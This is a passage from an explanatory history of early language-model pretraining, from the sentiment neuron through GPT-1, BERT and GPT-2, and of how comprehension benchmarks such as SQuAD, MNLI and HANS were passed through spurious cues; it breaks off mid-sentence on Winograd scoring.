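To find out what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues gave it a sentence and recorded the state of all 4,096 units at the end. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the sentence's sentiment from these numbers, without changing the network. Researchers now call this method probing. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time. The previous record was 90.2%, set by a combination of 30 models. The gain is only about 29 of the 1,821 test sentences, so the more impressive result is how few labels the classifier needed. With at most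 a few dozen labelled sentences, it matched systems trained on the full set of 6,920, and with a few hundred it beat all of them.

The classifier had put a very large weight on one unit. This unit's value rose and fell with the tone of the passage the network was reading, and by the end of a review it was usually clearly high or clearly low. Radford and colleagues classified the IMDB reviews by this number alone, calling a review positive if the number was above a threshold, and were right 92.30% of the time. A classifier using all 4,096 units was right 92.88% of the time. Almost everything the network retained about sentiment was therefore in this one unit, which became known as the sentiment neuron.

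They then fixed that unit's value while the network generated reviews. With the unit at +1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, it generated complaints about broken products and wasted money, although some of the negative reviews also contained praise. Probing alone can only show that information is present in a network. This causal intervention showed that the network was using the unit to make its predictions, because changing the unit changed the output in the expected direction.

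The study therefore gives better evidence than Elman's of comprehension as representation, though only of one simple property. It makes sense that this property came first, because a reviewer's opinion slightly changes the odds of many later words, such as "love", "waste" and "refund". Keeping track of it improves a network's predictions throughout the review, whereas keeping track of where Anna's key is in the story might help with only one word. The generated reviews had a consistent tone but were often confused about their subject. For example, one praised a weapon and then recommended it to men who love chess.

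Results on Yelp reviews also show how narrow the skill was. Radford and colleagues tested their method on 598,000 reviews of businesses, and it nearly reached its limit after about ten labelled examples. Ten thousand times as many labels improved accuracy by little more than one percentage point, to 95.22%. A simple classifier based only on which words and short phrases occurred in a review reached 95.64%. The researchers suggested that their model, trained on product reviews, had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere, and that it gave too much weight to the last few sentences of a long review. Their own classifier was also too simple to make full use of so many labels.

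The second test, SICK, involves rating how closely two sentences are related in meaning. The method's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.86 for an earlier network that had learned from novels by predicting the sentences before and after a given one. Radford and colleagues pointed out that the sentences in SICK describe images and videos ("A sea turtle is hunting for fish") and are unlike product reviews. But SICK also depends more than sentiment classification does on who does what to whom. Word and phrase counts alone classify nearly 92% of IMDB reviews correctly, so a high score on sentiment requires little understanding of how the words in a sentence fit together.

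In the podcast, Brockman concluded more generally that a network trained to predict characters would first learn spelling and punctuation, and would learn meaning only if it had capacity left over. He said the effect disappeared in a slightly smaller network, but gave no figures. He also said nobody knew what a larger network would do, because OpenAI could not yet run one. His account fits the arithmetic of prediction loss, since comprehension reduces the loss only slightly, after many easier gains.

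### ULMFiT and ELMo

If a network trained on Amazon reviews learns mostly about reviews, pretraining on more varied text should help. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder did this in January 2018 with a method called ULMFiT. They first trained an LSTM to predict the next word in about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They then continued next-word prediction on unlabelled text from the task, and finally trained the network on the labels. During training on the labels, they adjusted only the last layer at first and gradually included the earlier ones, to avoid erasing what the network had already learned.

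ULMFiT reduced the error on IMDB from the previous best of 5.9% to 4.6%. With 100 labelled reviews and about 50,000 unlabelled ones, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labels. Howard and Ruder also tested the method without the Wikipedia stage and found that general pretraining mattered most when the task itself offered little text to learn from. Without it, the error on their IMDB validation data rose only from 5.0% to 5.6%, but on a much smaller task, classifying questions by the kind of answer they call for, it rose from 5.7% to 10.7%.

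ELMo, which Matthew Peters and colleagues published a month later, replaced the single vector for each word with one that depended on the sentence. They trained one LSTM to predict the next word and another, running backwards, to predict the previous word. In the river sentence, the backward network has already processed "river" when it reaches "bank". ELMo combined the internal activity of both networks into a vector for each word, so "bank" got a different vector in a sentence about a loan. Other systems then used these vectors as input, usually without training the two language models further.

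Adding ELMo to existing systems reduced their errors by 6% to 20% on six tasks. On one task, finding the words in a text, including pronouns, that refer to the same person or thing, the score rose from 67.2 to 70.4 out of 100. Peters and colleagues also tested whether ELMo's vectors could identify which dictionary sense of a word a writer had used. The vectors scored 69.0, compared with 65.9 for always choosing the most common sense. ELMo clearly represented something about meaning in context, but it scored only modestly higher than a method that ignored context.

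### The transformer

All these networks read text one word at a time. To use something from the first sentence a thousand words later, a network has to keep it in memory through a thousand updates. Reading in sequence also makes training slow, because the network can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth.

In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a network without this kind of memory. Its central operation is attention, which lets each token collect information directly from other tokens. Every layer computes three vectors for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

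wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for each token add up to 1, and the token receives the average of the value vectors, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, according to these weights. One can think of the query as a description of what a token needs and the key as a description of what another token offers. In the river sentence, the query for "bank" might match the key for "river" well, and "bank" would then take in a large share of the value vector for "river".

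A network that predicts the next token must not have access to that token beforehand, so each token may collect information only from itself and earlier tokens. The transformer can still process all the tokens of a passage at once during training, which suits graphics processors well. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the text.

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation. Its English-to-German translations scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. This was more than two points above the previous best. They did not pretrain it on general text.

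### GPT-1

Sutskever saw the value of the transformer immediately, according to Levy's account, as related by The Algorithmic Bridge. Radford told Levy that he made more progress in the two weeks after switching to it than in the previous two years. In June 2018, Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues published a model later known as GPT-1 (GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer"). It had 117 million parameters and learned to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance and fantasy novels.

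GPT-1 was trained on books because their text continues for hundreds of pages. The model could process up to 512 tokens at a time, so keeping track of the story could improve its predictions. ELMo had trained on single sentences in shuffled order, so earlier sentences couldn't help it predict the next word.

For each task, the researchers added one small output layer and fine-tuned the whole network. They wrote every task as a single stretch of text. For example, to have the network decide whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two with a separator. The same network could then handle quite different tasks with almost no changes to its design, whereas earlier systems usually had a special structure for each.

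GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 datasets. The largest improvement was 8.9 percentage points, on choosing the right ending for a short story. The same transformer trained only on the tasks, without pretraining, averaged 59.9 instead of 74.7. A pretrained LSTM averaged 69.1. Most of the gain therefore came from pretraining on text prediction, although the transformer made that pretraining more useful.

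"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" also tested the model zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning. To classify reviews, the paper added the word "very" to the end of each one and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. This is Mahoney's argument on a small scale, since the answer to a question comes directly from the probabilities of text. Scores on several tasks rose steadily during pretraining, which suggests that the model was learning the skills as it got better at prediction. The scores remained below those of systems trained for the tasks.

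In an excerpt from Levy's history published by Longreads, Radford recalled a late night at the office when he kept thinking of things the model surely could not do, then wrote a quick test for each and found that it could "kind of" do them. The published results only partly support Levy's claim that GPT-1 outperformed everything before it and provided expertise in entirely new domains. GPT-1 did not lead on three of the datasets, its zero-shot results were rough, and good performance still required a separately fine-tuned copy for each task. DeepMind had also needed a separate network for each Atari game, but every copy of GPT-1 started with the same knowledge of language.

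### Language research at a games laboratory

This work was small compared with OpenAI's work on games. Pretraining GPT-1 took a month on eight graphics processors, or about 1 petaflop/s-day of computation. OpenAI Five's main training run started at the end of the same month and eventually used about 770 times as much. People moved between the two areas, including Rafal Jozefowicz, who co-wrote the sentiment study and also wrote the hand-coded Dota bot that OpenAI's first learning agent had to beat. In his podcast interview, Brockman mentioned the Amazon model briefly as an example in an answer about faster hardware, and most of the rest was about Dota.

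Testimony in a lawsuit gives a later and more disputed account of how people at OpenAI received the language models. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and its main early donor, sued Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman in 2024 over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. On May 5, 2026, Brockman testified that Musk had called an early model "stupid" and told its developers that "kids on the internet" could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). Brockman said the incident so dismayed one early employee that they nearly left the field.

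It is unclear which model this was. NBC News' *OpenAI co-founder says he feared Musk would 'physically attack' him* (2026) identified it as GPT-1 but gave no date for the remark. Musk resigned from OpenAI in February 2018, four months before the company published GPT-1, so the remark may have been about an unfinished version or an earlier model. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* is less specific, quoting Brockman as saying that Musk "didn't recognize that spark" in a working version of the early technology.

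Brockman was a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion, and he told the story to show that Musk did not understand AI well enough to run the company. KTVU's *Musk v. Altman* reported that Musk's lawyer portrayed Brockman as an incompetent co-founder who wanted to get rich. The NBC report included no reply from Musk to the story. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so its verdict did not depend on whether Brockman's account was true. The 2017 podcast is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought at the time, because Brockman had no lawsuit to win then. Even if Musk did call the model stupid, that would have been a natural reaction to the text these models wrote. The models' promise was easier to see in what researchers could read from a single unit, or in the scores after fine-tuning.

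### BERT

Google answered GPT-1 in October 2018 with BERT, by Jacob Devlin and three colleagues. GPT-1 could use only the words to the left of the one it was predicting. BERT hid a word in the middle and used both sides. With the river sentence, the two tasks look like this:

- Next-word prediction: "She sat on the ___". The rest of the sentence is out of sight, so "chair", "floor" and "bank" are all reasonable.
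- Masked-word prediction: "She sat on the ___ and watched the river rise". The word "river" now makes "bank" much more likely.

BERT's training selected 15% of the tokens in each passage for prediction. It replaced most of these with a blank, replaced some with a random token, and left the rest unchanged. Real tasks contain no blanks, so BERT also needed useful representations of ordinary words, which this mixture trained it to form. BERT also learned to predict whether the second of two passages had really followed the first. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and the same kind of book collection that GPT-1 had used. As with GPT-1, researchers then added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole network for each task.

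Devlin and colleagues reported average scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, of 75.1 for GPT-1, 79.6 for a BERT of about the same size and 82.1 for a BERT three times as large. Part of BERT's advantage could have come from its additional training text, so they also trained a version on the same data that could use only the words to the left of each position. The version that could use words on both sides was much better at recognising paraphrases, which requires comparing two sentences in detail (86.5% against 77.5%), but only slightly better at judging the overall tone of a single sentence (92.6% against 92.1%).

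Masked prediction also had a disadvantage. A next-word model gives the probability of a whole text by the chain rule, and it can write by choosing one token after another. BERT does neither directly, because it fills gaps in existing text. Mahoney's argument that a perfect predictor could answer any question therefore applies to training like GPT-1's but not, in that simple form, to BERT's. This seemed minor in 2018 because researchers mostly wanted a network to fine-tune, and BERT was better for that than GPT-1. On SQuAD, the best-known test of reading comprehension, BERT scored higher than the human reference group.

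## Comprehension tests and how models passed them for the wrong reasons (2016 to 2019)

BERT's score on SQuAD in October 2018 seemed to show that a computer could read better than people. SQuAD was one of several tests from these years that judged comprehension by behaviour, and fine-tuned models reached the human scores on the best-known ones within two and a half years. Other researchers then found that much of this success came from spurious cues, surface patterns that reveal the answer without the skill the test is meant to measure.

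### SQuAD and the F1 score

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* to be a reading test with enough questions to train a neural network. They paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers. Each answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", taken from the phrase "falls under gravity". The crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions in total.

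This format makes automatic scoring easy. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to an answer in the key, ignoring punctuation and articles. The F1 score also gives credit for partly correct answers. Precision is the share of the words in the answer that are also in the key, recall is the share of the words in the key that are also in the answer, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

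If the key is "New York" and a system answers "in New York", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, but the exact-match score is 0. If the key lists several answers, the system's answer is scored against the one it matches best. A system's overall score is its average F1 over all questions, usually multiplied by 100.

Most SQuAD questions ask for a single fact. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 of them and judged that only 13.6% required combining several sentences.

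### Tests of other skills

People usually ask questions in conversation, where each one builds on what came before. For *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) paired crowdworkers to talk about a passage, with one asking questions and the other answering. In one passage, Jessica is turning 80 and expects her granddaughter, her daughter and her daughter's husband. The questioner asked whether she planned to have visitors, then "How many?" and then "Who?" The answerer had to count the visitors to reply "Three" to the second question. "Who?" makes no sense without the earlier questions, and about 70% of sampled questions depended on the conversation in this way. The best system scored 65.4 F1, compared with 88.8 for people.

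In the MNLI test, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In one example, a speaker on the telephone recalls that someone else noticed something and that it was really funny. The hypothesis "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all" contradicts this. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 such pairs. They took the premises from ten kinds of speech and writing and asked crowdworkers to write three hypotheses for each, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect.

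The Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. If we replace "big" with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Because only one word changes, knowing which words usually occur together should give a system little help, while a person who knows about objects and containers has no difficulty. Later language models did so well on the challenge that it stopped being a useful test.

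*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) turned word prediction into a comprehension test, using passages from novels with the last word removed. In one passage, a woman says she thought she was going to lose her baby, and a man replies that he was scared too. The passage ends with "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ___?", and the missing word is "miscarriage". Paperno and colleagues kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the last word from the whole passage and ten others failed to guess it from the last sentence alone. About 1 candidate in 25 survived, which left 10,022 passages. LAMBADA therefore collects the rare cases in which comprehension makes a large difference to predicting a word. These cases hardly affect a model's average loss on ordinary text.

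No language model that Paperno and colleagues tested got more than 1% of the missing words right. Scores were low partly because the researchers had already removed passages that were too easy for four simple language models. But more than 80% of the missing words also appear earlier in the passage, so even picking one of its 70 or so words at random would be right about 1% of the time.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) averaged results on nine existing tasks into a single score. The tasks included MNLI, converted versions of SQuAD and the Winograd schemas, and judgements of grammar, sentiment and paraphrase. Some had only a few hundred or a few thousand training examples, which favoured models that had already learned something about language. Models made little progress on the Winograd task for about a year, and many teams submitted the more common of its two answers for every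 item, which scored 65%.

In May 2019 many of the same researchers published *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a harder successor with eight tasks. They tested candidate tasks on both BERT and people, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people. In one of the tasks they kept, the system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to choose whether this happened because the sun was rising or because the grass was cut.

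### How quickly models reached the human scores

| Date | Test | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | SQuAD (F1) | 77.8 | 91.2 |
| July 2017 | SQuAD (F1) | 84.7 | 91.2 |
| October 2018 | SQuAD (F1) | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| April 2018 | GLUE | 70.0 | 87.1 |
| October 2018 | GLUE | 80.2 | 87.1 |
| May 2019 | GLUE | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| July 2019 | GLUE | 88.4 | 87.1 |

On SQuAD's stricter exact-match score, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft had already slightly exceeded the human score of 82.3 in January 2018. On GLUE, models outscored people 15 months after the test appeared. On SuperGLUE, they took slightly longer, until January 2021.

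The human scores are less reliable than the table suggests. At least three people answered each test question in SQuAD. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second person's answer against the others, which gave a human F1 of 86.8. Most mismatches were trivial, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". According to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), the figure of 91.2 comes from a revised version of the test, for which the researchers collected additional answers. Extra answers can raise a score because only the best match counts. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, measured human F1 on SQuAD differently and reported 80.7. BERT's two-point lead is small compared with these differences.

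Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated human performance on GLUE by giving crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 examples of each task, while models had up to 393,000 training examples for a single task. They called their estimate conservative, and trained experts would probably have scored higher. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes similar problems with SuperGLUE, where some human scores are based on 100 test items and a majority vote of five people. A score of about 94% on 100 items is uncertain by around five points in either direction, and a majority vote usually does better than one person.

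### Distracting sentences

Even a perfect human baseline would not show how the models got their answers. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this by adding a sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. When Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," a leading system changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

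To write these sentences, a program replaced names, numbers and other important words in the question, invented an answer of the right type and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar, producing up to five versions of each sentence. Jia and Liang used whichever version lowered a model's score most. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In a closer analysis of four models, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

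People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but counting only the worst of several attempts exaggerates the drop, because people make occasional mistakes anyway. When Jia and Liang added one randomly chosen version instead, people scored 89.2, while the sixteen models averaged about 47. The models had mostly learned to find a phrase of the right type near words from the question.

Training on such sentences helped much less than it appeared to. One model's score on paragraphs with distracting sentences rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after it trained on similar ones. Jia and Liang then moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different invented answers, and the same model scored 39.2. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

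These results show that a score in the seventies or low eighties on SQuAD was weak evidence of comprehension. They don't measure how well a pretrained transformer reads, because all sixteen models came before GPT-1 and BERT. A later version, SQuAD 2.0, added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, so a system also had to recognise when no answer was available.

### Guessing entailment without the premise

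The crowdworkers who wrote hypotheses for MNLI and its predecessor SNLI had to work quickly, and they fell into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so one sentence should not be enough to determine the label. The classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% of the time on MNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

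To contradict a premise, people often added "nobody", "no" or "never", as in the MNLI example about the telephone call. In SNLI, where the premises describe photographs, they also used "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. To write something that must be true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses they added a reason or purpose, which made these sentences longer. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged the last two habits. Their example premise is about two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence is "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral one adds that the dogs are running "to catch a stick".

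To test whether models used these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items by whether their classifier had guessed the label correctly. On MNLI, the best of three leading models was right 87.6% of the time on the items that the classifier got right and 64.1% on the others. The model clearly relied on cues, but it must also have used the premise, because 64.1% is well above chance. Its score on the harder items may even understate its ability, because in many of them the usual cues point to the wrong label.

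Removing the easy items does not solve the problem, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign that a hypothesis is not a contradiction. Replacing the human writers with language models does not solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in hypotheses that language models wrote. As late as April 2026, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* described a training method meant to reduce the influence of "not", "nobody" and "never" in SNLI.

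### Word overlap and the HANS test

BERT was right on 84% of MNLI's test items. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that it had learned to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise. MNLI's training data contain 2,419 pairs with this complete overlap, and "entailment" is the correct label for 2,158 of them (89%).

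McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS with 30,000 sentence pairs that all have complete overlap. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them. The other half contains pairs like these:

| What the hypothesis takes from the premise | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its words, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
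| An unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

Random guessing would give 50%. When the hypothesis did follow from the premise, BERT was right at least 95% of the time, because it answered "entailment" to nearly everything. It gave that answer every time the two sentences differed only in which noun was the subject and which the object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Three models without BERT's pretraining did about as badly or worse.

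HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were right about equally often whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so they were not using BERT's shortcut.

### Choosing the missing step of an argument

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which a system reads a claim and a reason and picks the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The system has to choose between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", which supports the claim, and "All other search engines redirect to Google", which undermines it.

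In the best of 20 training runs, BERT got 77% right, three points below people without training in the task. This surprised Niven and Kao, because the answer depends on knowledge about search engines and monopolies that the test does not supply. They found that the correct assumption contained certain words, especially "not", more often than the wrong one. BERT reached 71% when they trained and tested it on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason.

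To remove these cues, they added a copy of every item with the claim reversed. If the original claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the copy claims that it is, and the other assumption becomes the correct one. Each pair of assumptions therefore appeared twice with opposite answers, so a system that looked only at the assumptions would get exactly half of the items right. BERT, still trained on the original items, averaged 50% and never exceeded 53%.

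Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. This seems right for their fine-tuned model, but they fine-tuned it on only 1,210 examples, and in 5 of the 20 runs it failed to learn even those. With so few examples, many containing an easy cue, fine-tuning could have produced the same result even if pretraining had taught BERT something useful.

### Did the shortcuts come from pretraining or fine-tuning?

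McCoy and colleagues thought much of the fault lay in the fine-tuning data. Other experiments had shown that BERT can tell the subject of a sentence from its object, so it probably had the information to distinguish "The senators mentioned the artist" from the reverse. But fine-tuning on MNLI rarely required that information. Of the 261 training pairs that contradict the shortcut, 133 have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a separate rule about "not".

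They then added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the MNLI training data, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100%, and its accuracy on MNLI did not fall. Since BERT could have memorised the sentence patterns, they repeated the experiment with some patterns left out of training. BERT correctly labelled every pair with the subject and object swapped, though it had not trained on that pattern. But it got every passive sentence wrong when the only passives in its training data had the opposite label. On a separate test of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The extra training had taught BERT something more general than the sentence patterns, but it still used shortcuts.

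The outcome of fine-tuning also depends on chance, and models that score about the same on an ordinary test can have very different abilities. In "BERTs of a feather do not generalize together" (2019), McCoy and two colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random choices made during training. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the pairs with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%.

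Later models did better on HANS even without extra examples. Lifu Tu and colleagues (2020), in "An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models", reported that the largest version of RoBERTa, a model like BERT with much more pretraining, got a little over three quarters of HANS right after fine-tuning on MNLI. They attributed the advantage of pretrained models to learning more from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. When such examples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models without pretraining. So the shortcut came from the fine-tuning data, and more pretraining made it easier to unlearn.

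There is also some evidence that BERT used relevant knowledge on tests of common sense. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used questions such as where a bird might live, and measured how often the correct answer's highest attention weight was on the related word in the question, such as "bird". Before fine-tuning, this happened 47% of the time in the best of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights, compared with 11% by chance. BERT also answered more accurately when these links were stronger. But the average over all 144 sets was only 12%, and the correlation with accuracy does not prove that the links produced the answers.

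### What makes a comprehension test informative

A high score on a test means little if a system without the skill could also get it, so it helps to build such systems and run them on the test. GLUE included a separate set of 1,100 sentence pairs written by experts. Its designers trained two classifiers to guess entailment from the hypothesis alone, and both scored close to chance on these pairs. The leading models did much worse on the expert-written pairs than on the main test. In July 2019, when the best GLUE score already exceeded the human score, Wang and colleagues reported 0.42 for models and 0.80 for people on these pairs, on a scale where guessing gives 0.

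Trying out simple systems only reveals the cues that someone has thought of. Matched pairs, as in the original Winograd schemas, also guard against cues that no one has thought of. When two sentences differ only in "big" and "small" and have different answers, a system that ignores that difference gives the same answer to both and gets one right. It scores 50% if each sentence counts separately, but 0% if only complete pairs count. GLUE scored its converted Winograd sentences one by one, so it didn't have this protection.

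The test should also differ from the training data in ways that don't matter to a person. SQuAD, SNLI and MNLI each took their training and test items from the same crowdworkers' output, so shortcuts that worked in training also worked on the test. Jia and Liang changed both the position of the added sentence and the invented answers, which exposed such shortcuts in the model they had retrained.

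Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. A fine-tuned model can fail because pretraining taught it too little or because fine-tuning taught it a shortcut, and a low score on HANS alone is not enough to tell which. Testing the pretrained model zero-shot rules out the second explanation, since the model never trains on the examples that contain the cues. But it may then fail because it does not recognise the task, or succeed because its pretraining text included the test material, a problem called test contamination.

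## GPT-2 and reading comprehension without training on the task (2019)

In February 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which tested what pretrained language models could do without fine-tuning. The four models had learned only to predict the next token of web pages, and the largest was called GPT-2. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 did about as well as some systems that had trained on CoQA's own examples.

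Radford and colleagues wanted to know why the systems of the time failed so easily, as they did on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. They suspected that each system was trained too narrowly, on one task and one kind of text. Training on many tasks at once seemed a natural remedy, but the two most ambitious attempts had combined only 10 and 17 tasks. Radford and colleagues thought a general system might need hundreds or thousands of tasks, which people were unlikely to build by hand.

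### Tasks written as text

A system that performs one task needs to estimate p(output | input), such as the probability of a French sentence given the English one. A general system might receive the same English sentence and have to translate it, summarise it or answer a question about it. It therefore needs to estimate

p(output | input, task).

All three parts can be text. A translation example can consist of the words "translate to french", then some English, then the same thing in French. A reading comprehension example can consist of "answer the question", then a document, a question and an answer. A language model's loss on such an example has two parts:

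−log₂ P(task, input, output) = −log₂ P(task, input) − log₂ P(output | task, input)

The last term is the loss that supervised training minimises. A model with the lowest possible loss on the whole text must also have the lowest possible loss on the answer, even though nobody has marked which words are the answer. This extends Mahoney's argument about perfect prediction from questions to any task that people can write down. The argument does not establish whether real training gets close enough to the optimum. In preliminary experiments, large language models learned several tasks from text in this form, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

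Many web pages demonstrate a task, though they seldom label it clearly. Radford and colleagues found translations between English and French scattered through their training text. On one page, a man named Burr says he hates the word "perfume" and adds, "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" To predict the last word well, a model must have learned that French follows "in French" and that "parfum" is the French for "perfume". Another page quotes the saying "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose" and gives the English after the words "which translates as". The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn to recognise and perform such tasks because this would improve its predictions.

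### The training text and the models

Radford and colleagues therefore wanted text as varied as possible. They collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points of "karma", Reddit's measure of other users' approval. This excluded much of the unintelligible material in larger web collections. They started with 45 million links and, after removing duplicates and cleaning the text, had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, which they called WebText. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, and tried to leave out pages that were not in English.

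The four models were transformers much like GPT-1, but they could process 1,024 tokens at a time instead of 512. They had 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. The smallest was the size of GPT-1, and the second smallest the size of the larger BERT. Their vocabulary could represent any string of characters, so they could assign a probability to the text of any test.

### Answering questions about a passage

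A prompt is the text that a model receives and continues. For each CoQA question, the prompt contained the passage, the conversation so far, the new question and finally "A:". GPT-2 then repeatedly added the most probable next token, and the researchers took the resulting text as its answer. They did not instruct it to answer from the passage.

GPT-2 scored 55 F1 on CoQA's development questions, compared with about 89 for people. Reddy and colleagues, who made the test, had trained five systems on its examples. These scored 27.5, 45.4, 54.7, 66.2 and 67.2 on the same questions, so GPT-2 matched or beat three of them. (OpenAI's own comparison was with four systems.)

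GPT-2's match with the third system is less impressive than it sounds, because that system could only copy phrases from the passage and so did very badly on yes-or-no questions, which make up a fifth of the test. When Reddy and colleagues let it answer yes or no as well, its score rose from 54.7 to 67.2. GPT-2 scored twice as high as the weakest system, which tended to give common answers whether or not they appeared in the passage.

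Two of the wrong answers the researchers published have quite different causes. One passage describes the 2008 Olympic torch relay, which included an ascent of Mount Everest. Asked "And did they climb any mountains?", GPT-2 answered "Everest". It had found the relevant fact but got no credit, because three of four people had answered "yes" and the fourth "unknown". Another passage says that a woman named Catherine lives in Sweden. Asked where she lived, GPT-2 answered "Stockholm", which is a reasonable guess about someone in Sweden, but the passage never mentions the city.

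Radford and colleagues also warned that GPT-2 often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. The CoQA passage about Jessica's birthday names four people, so a name picked at random would be right about a quarter of the time. The researchers did not report how often GPT-2 used this shortcut, or how it scored on the questions without the passage, the kind of check that had exposed the cues in MNLI. An unknown share of the 55 points therefore came from correct guesses.

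Systems trained on examples of the task scored well above GPT-2. One based on BERT was already close to the human score when GPT-2 appeared, and in September 2019 the *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* described a system that scored 90.7 on the test questions, compared with 88.8 for people.

### Choosing what a pronoun refers to

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, had found a way to test a language model on Winograd schemas without training it on any. They replaced the pronoun with each of the two candidates and took the sentence to which the model assigned the higher probability as its answer. For "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the two versions end in "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big".

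They computed this in two ways. Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence, which the chain rule divides into three factors for a candidate c:

P(beginning) × P(c | beginning) × P(ending | beginning, c)

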